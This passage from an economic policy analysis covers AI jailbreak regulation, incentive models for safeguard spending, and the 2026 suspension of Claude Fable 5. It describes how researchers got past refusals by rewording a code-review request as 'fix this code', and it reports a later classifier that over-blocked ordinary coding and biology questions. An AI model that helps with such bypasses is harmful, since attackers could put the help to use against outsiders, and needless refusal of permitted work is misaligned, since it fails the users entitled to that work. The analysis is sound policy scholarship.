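US senators have discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described their draft in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

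The duty would resemble the one in negligence law, but a developer might have to show its precautions before anyone was hurt. Its strength would depend on who tests the models, which the negotiators were still disputing. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. If developers could satisfy the duty with their own test results, it would do much less to improve jailbreak resistance.

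The draft would also override state AI laws. Losing a $1 million penalty in California would hardly change a large developer's incentives, but the public could lose the frameworks developers publish if the federal law didn't require them. The loss would be much greater if the override extended to tort law, which is mostly state law and gives victims their main way to make a developer pay. The senators had not published any text, so the override's scope was unclear.

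The talks then stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 29 September 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that election. They plan to introduce bills on independent testing and company liability after they take control in January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

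They could build on a bipartisan bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. This bill, too, would replace differing state standards with uniform national ones. President Trump would have to sign any of these bills, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

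### How much a fine changes spending

Suppose the developer in the running example has a turnover of $50 billion a year. The largest possible EU fine is then $1.5 billion. Suppose also that a developer that spends nothing on resistance has a 5% chance each year of receiving that fine, and that this chance falls with spending in the same proportion as the harm. Like the rest of the example, these numbers are invented. The expected fine, in millions of dollars, is

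75 / (1 + *z*/10)

If the fine were the developer's only reason to invest in resistance, it would keep spending until (1 + *z*/10)² = 7.5, or $17.4 million a year. The harm would fall from $400 million to $146 million. The fine has the same effect as making the developer pay for about 19% of the harm. Victims receive none of the money, but as with legal fees, that doesn't change the developer's incentive.

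The next table shows how the result changes with the chance of a fine. Its last two columns include the 5% of the harm that the developer already bears.

| Yearly chance of the fine with no spending | Spending, fine alone ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) | Spending, fine plus 5% share ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 4.1 | 283 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 400 | 6.6 | 241 |
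| 1% | 2.2 | 327 | 8.7 | 214 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 146 | 20.8 | 130 |
| 10% | 28.7 | 103 | 31.2 | 97 |
| 20% | 44.8 | 73 | 46.6 | 71 |

For the fine alone to produce the best level of spending for society, $53.2 million, its yearly chance would have to be about 27%.

The chance of the maximum fine is the chance that someone detects the weak safeguards multiplied by the chance that the Commission then proves a breach and imposes that fine. If outsiders notice weak safeguards half the time, and one in ten of those cases ends in the maximum fine, the chance is 5%. If outsiders always noticed them, it would be 10%, and the harm would fall by another $43 million with the same fine.

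Detection takes skilled staff. When the Commission published the code, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They pointed out that Britain's AISI had recruited leading specialists despite having no regulation to enforce. An office that can't jailbreak a model itself has to rely on developers' reports and whatever outside researchers publish.

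A developer can also respond to a fine by hiding its weaknesses. With a 5% chance of a fine, the developer's spending and expected fines total $44.8 million a year. If secrecy halved that chance, the total would fall to $28.7 million, so the developer could gain by paying up to $16 million a year for concealment. The harm would rise to $207 million. The EU's rules partly counter this, because giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model can bring a fine up to the same maximum. California's law also protects some employees who report dangers.

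The EU caps fines based on a developer's turnover, not on the harm its model could do. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion faces a fine of at most $30 million. A 5% chance of that fine would not lead it to spend anything on resistance, even if its model could do as much damage as the larger company's. California's $1 million penalty is a weaker incentive. Even if the developer in the example were certain to pay it every year unless it improved its safeguards, its first dollar of spending would save it only ten cents. A penalty of that size can get a company to publish a document, which costs little, but not to build an expensive defence.

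Losing access to a market may be a stronger threat than any of these fines. If a fifth of the developer's sales were in the EU, a three-month recall would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller, but some customers might not come back. In June, the US government's export control order against Fable 5 showed that officials can take a leading model offline without imposing a fine.

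### What different rules reward

A rule can apply to the outcome a developer achieves, the process it follows or the information it discloses.

| Type of rule | Example | What it rewards | Cheapest way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A fine if independent experts jailbreak the model in under 20 hours | Resistance, by any method | Preparing only for the attacks in the test |
| Process | The EU code's cycle of assessment and safeguards | Careful testing and records | Completing each step but doing little about the results |
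| Disclosure | California's published frameworks | Accurate statements | Promising very little |

Outcome rules create the most direct incentive. A developer that finds a cheaper way to resist attacks keeps the savings, and a developer with a weak model has to pay even if its paperwork is excellent. But these rules require an outcome that someone can measure. Actual harm is a poor choice when the worst harm is rare and too large for the developer to pay for. Resistance in tests is a better choice, and the Commission can measure it because it has the right to evaluate models. Testers would have to keep changing their attacks, since a developer that knew the test could train its classifiers to pass it.

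Process rules suit dangers that are hard to measure. They apply before release, when the developer can still afford any penalty. They also produce records that a court can later use to decide whether the developer was careful. But a developer can carry out every assessment properly and still define acceptable risk too loosely.

Disclosure rules work only if someone responds to the information. Customers have shown little sign of doing so, but a published framework could be more useful to a victim's lawyer or a regulator. Disclosure rules also cost little to enforce, so they make sense alongside the other two, though they are a poor substitute for them.

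As with negligence, the same penalty can reduce harm more when the standard is clear. In the example with a 5% chance of a fine, the cheapest way to break the rules costs the developer $44.8 million a year, including expected fines. If the regulator specified a level of resistance and never fined a developer that reached it, the developer would meet any standard that cost less than $44.8 million. A standard costing $44 million would reduce the harm to $74 million, about half of what remains when the chance of a fine falls only gradually with spending. But the developer would not meet a standard that cost $53.2 million. The EU code's standard of "appropriate" safeguards is too vague to create such a sharp cut-off.

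### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulators can also regulate the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's AI model for hospitals. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

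A simple example with invented numbers shows how a minimum safety standard can backfire. Each point of safety brings in $100,000 of revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding *x* points costs a company *x*² thousand dollars, so 10 points cost $100,000 and 20 points cost $400,000.

1. **Without regulation,** each company adds points until the next one costs it $50,000, its share of the revenue. Each adds 25, so the product has 50. The developer receives $2.5 million and spends $625,000, which leaves $1.875 million.
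2. **The regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points.** This looks harmless, because the product already has 50.
3. **The developer now cuts its own safety work to zero.** The specialist has to supply all 40 points to sell the product legally. The developer receives $2 million and spends nothing, so it is better off than before.
4. **The specialist stays in the market.** It receives $2 million and spends $1.6 million, which is still a profit. It has no reason to go beyond 40, because another point would cost more than its $50,000 share.

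The rule has lowered the product's safety from 50 points to 40. Without the rule, the developer could not have cut its own work this way, because the specialist would have added only 25 points. Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum can lower safety only if it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without it. A rule that applies to the developer alone doesn't lower safety. In the example, requiring 30 points from the developer would raise the total to 55, because the specialist would still add its 25.

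Rules on both companies can even leave both better off. If the developer had to supply 50 points and the finished product had to reach 100, each company would earn $2.5 million instead of $1.875 million. Each invested too little before because half of the benefit went to the other, and under the rules each can count on the other to do its part.

This backfiring effect doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, where a provider bargains with its clients over fees. If the provider does less safety work, the clients raise safety to the level they want. The companies agree on the fee after the provider has done its safety work, so a provider that leaves more work to its clients gets a lower fee. If the two companies in the example split their joint gain equally through such a fee, the product would have 75 points, and a minimum of 40 would have no effect.

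The result is a good reason to place duties on the developer, as the EU code and the state frontier laws do, and not only on the businesses that build on its models. An attacker can avoid the safeguards those businesses add by using the developer's own chatbot.

The danger that a weak rule will backfire is probably smaller for jailbreaks that harm outsiders. In the model, safety brings in revenue, so companies do some safety work voluntarily, and a weak rule can displace it. Customers pay very little for protection that benefits only outsiders, so there is less voluntary work to displace, although a weak rule may also achieve almost nothing.

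## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

The US government has once forced a leading AI model off the market over a jailbreak, without a fine or a lawsuit. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department restricted who could use it, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide. The order cost the company far more than most of the penalties in the new AI laws would. Whether the order gave developers a reason to make their models harder to jailbreak depends on what prompted it and what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted.

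### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

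On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

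Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after customers had gone without it for 18 full days.

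### What the researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic showed her the report, and she writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

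Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. It was still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic meant to block the first request and rewording it produced much the same help. But it was a mild one. Anthropic later found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

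Anthropic's account changed a little. Its statement on the night of the shutdown described the technique as a way to identify a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June. If other models could write the same code, it adds little to the danger, but officials who had read Amazon's report may have thought that Anthropic was playing down the jailbreak.

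The outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed the research and agreed with the company. He also organised an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. She received the report from Anthropic, but told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

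### The administration's case

Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had refused. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch, while an administration official said the company released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen.

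Anthropic was probably right about the severity, but officials had no quick way to confirm that. CNAS pointed out at the time that the government had no established process for judging a jailbreak. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, about a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. If officials saw a 1% chance that the bypass would lead to $50 billion of damage before anyone could check it, the expected harm would be $500 million, which could justify a short pause. An 18-day pause is much harder to justify on those grounds, because experts could test the technique on other models within a few days.

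The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. Weeks earlier, officials had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a foreign telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* describes Amazon's findings as the last straw. The order also covered Mythos 5, which fits this explanation. Users of that model had no need to jailbreak it, because Anthropic had already removed its safeguards against hacking for them.

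TechSpot's headline is about another claim involving the NSA, that Mythos had broken into the agency's classified systems. If true, this shows how much damage the underlying model could do without safeguards. It would make a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 more alarming, but it isn't evidence that Amazon had found one.

### What the British tests had shown

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, shows that AISI's testers had a narrower jailbreak within a few hours. It got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably, and they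 were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

The statement was accurate under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards, and acknowledges that AISI had made progress towards one. AISI's first jailbreak might have met FAR.AI's looser definition, which requires success more than 75% of the time in one field of misuse, but AISI gave no success rate.

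Anthropic's statement also said that the possible jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. This is harder to defend, because answers to questions about offensive hacking don't obviously fit that description. They may have been no better than a weaker model's, but this isn't clear from AISI's summary. AISI also warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long attacks.

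The *System Card* contains at least one result that looks more serious than Amazon's. The company Trajectory Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's and got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the technique to the final safeguards took five days. Anthropic published this on launch day, yet the order followed a phone call about a milder finding. Officials seem to have responded more to who raised the alarm than to how much help an attacker could get.

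Other tests in the same document suggest that the safeguards were strong. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. However, the participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. They also had more restrictions than real attackers would have, since they could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or back up and try again after a block.

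### The demand to block every jailbreak

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Axios listed such safeguards as one way to resolve the dispute but noted that perfect resistance may be impossible. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

The running example shows why such a demand makes a poor standard. The best level of spending for society is $53.2 million a year, at which about 6% of attempts still succeed. Cutting that to 1% would cost $390 million a year, and the extra $337 million would prevent only $53 million of harm. No budget brings the success rate to zero, so the only sure way to comply is to stop selling the model.

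A standard that nobody can meet also gives developers little reason to improve. Developers with excellent safeguards and those with mediocre ones would all fail it, and all would depend on officials choosing not to act. The government eventually accepted much less than this standard required.

### What Anthropic did to get the model back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and opened the reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power for testing, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. So the threat of a longer shutdown led Anthropic to put more people and money into safeguards within weeks.

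The classifier is the least impressive of these changes. The 99% figure covers one technique, which gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the change hurt defenders most, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

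According to Anthropic, the government's own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In September, Anthropic decided to let users of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the company also widened the classifiers' safety margin again, so it had not relaxed everything. But if blocking requests to search for software flaws had been important for national security in June, it is odd that Anthropic could stop blocking them three months later.

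The earlier access and the monitoring are likely to matter more. They can help against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, including serious ones.

### What the lost days cost

Anthropic hasn't published what the suspension cost, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. The $16.8 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026 is about $183 million a day, or $3.3 billion over 18 days. Most of that would have come from other models, which stayed on sale, and many of Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 and keep paying Anthropic. The table estimates the lost revenue under different assumptions about Fable 5's share of revenue and how many of its users switched.

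| Share of revenue Fable 5 would have earned | A quarter of it lost ($ million) | Half of it lost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 164 |
| 20% | 164 | 329 |
| 40% | 329 | 657 |

A revenue loss of between $100 million and $400 million seems plausible. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Anthropic was probably earning less in June than in the following quarter. It had also planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, so it lost little direct revenue from subscribers in the first ten days of the shutdown. Any savings on computing would make the lost profit smaller than the lost revenue.

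Lasting damage could matter more. If the shutdown permanently drove away customers worth 1% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $670 million in the first year alone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to find every product that relied on the two models and consider how to reroute it. A company that has done this can leave a supplier more easily next time.

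Even the middle estimate of $329 million would pay for the assumed doubling of Anthropic's safeguards team, at $25 million a year, for 13 years.

### Which behaviour the threat rewards

The threat of such an expensive suspension could be a strong incentive if better safeguards made one less likely. Suppose the developer in the running example would lose $330 million from a suspension and has a 20% chance of one each year if it spends nothing on safeguards. If that chance falls in proportion to the harm, the developer would spend $15.7 million a year in response to this threat alone, reducing the harm from $400 million to $156 million.

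If officials suspend a model over any bypass they hear about, however mild, spending on resistance hardly changes the chance of a suspension, because someone will always find a mild bypass. The developer gets more for its money by improving its relations with the government. One person familiar with the order told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House". The order could have that effect without making any model harder to jailbreak.

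A developer could also reduce the risk by letting fewer people look for weaknesses. Suppose each outside team that tests a model independently has a 10% chance of finding a mild bypass that alarms officials. With ten teams, the chance that at least one finds such a bypass is about 65%, compared with 10% for an equally resistant model tested by one team. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Amazon could have tested it without an invitation, and Anthropic's openness didn't clearly cause the suspension. But a developer that saw what happened has less reason to invite testers or publish what they find.

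A published standard would fix much of this. If officials acted only on jailbreaks above a stated level of severity, as CNAS recommends, developers could lower their risk by preventing serious ones and would lose little by disclosing the rest. Such a standard would also have let Anthropic show on the first day that the finding was minor.

The government had one defensible reason for treating Anthropic differently. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were no more capable than Mythos. Stricter treatment of more capable models makes sense because jailbreaking them can do more damage. But it gives a developer with weak safeguards and a slightly less capable model no reason to improve those safeguards until its model catches up.

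### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and develops its own AI models. It therefore stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and seller, but could gain as a competitor. It also had a direct interest in better safeguards, because hackers might use a jailbroken model to attack the computer systems it runs for many businesses and governments.

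Nobody has shown that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor, and its conduct is consistent with honest concern. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan. They found it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

The episode shows how a company could use an exaggerated jailbreak report against a competitor. Competitors have the skill to find jailbreaks and a motive to exaggerate them, and the names of the other companies that called officials have not been published. Their reports are still useful because competitors may find weaknesses that a developer's own staff would miss. But before anyone acts on a report, an independent body needs to reproduce the attack and try it on other models, including those of the company that reported it.

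### Whether other developers changed their safeguards

Moussouris wrote in July that every US model was now under pressure to adopt over-sensitive safeguards to avoid the same treatment. This pressure is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of what it changed. Before the wider release of GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI gave the government a preview that *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as mandatory. OpenAI also blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported before that release. It had worked with AISI in the same way on GPT-5.5 before the suspension, so it might have blocked them anyway.

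The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies is coming into use. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Shared terms for severity could shorten the next dispute, though they don't make a model harder to jailbreak.

SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind have the most room to improve but show the least sign of having reacted. In July, Timm and colleagues could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply, and in August neither company had a programme that accepted reports of jailbreaks. A month or two may not have been enough time to build better safeguards, but the companies could have started accepting reports.
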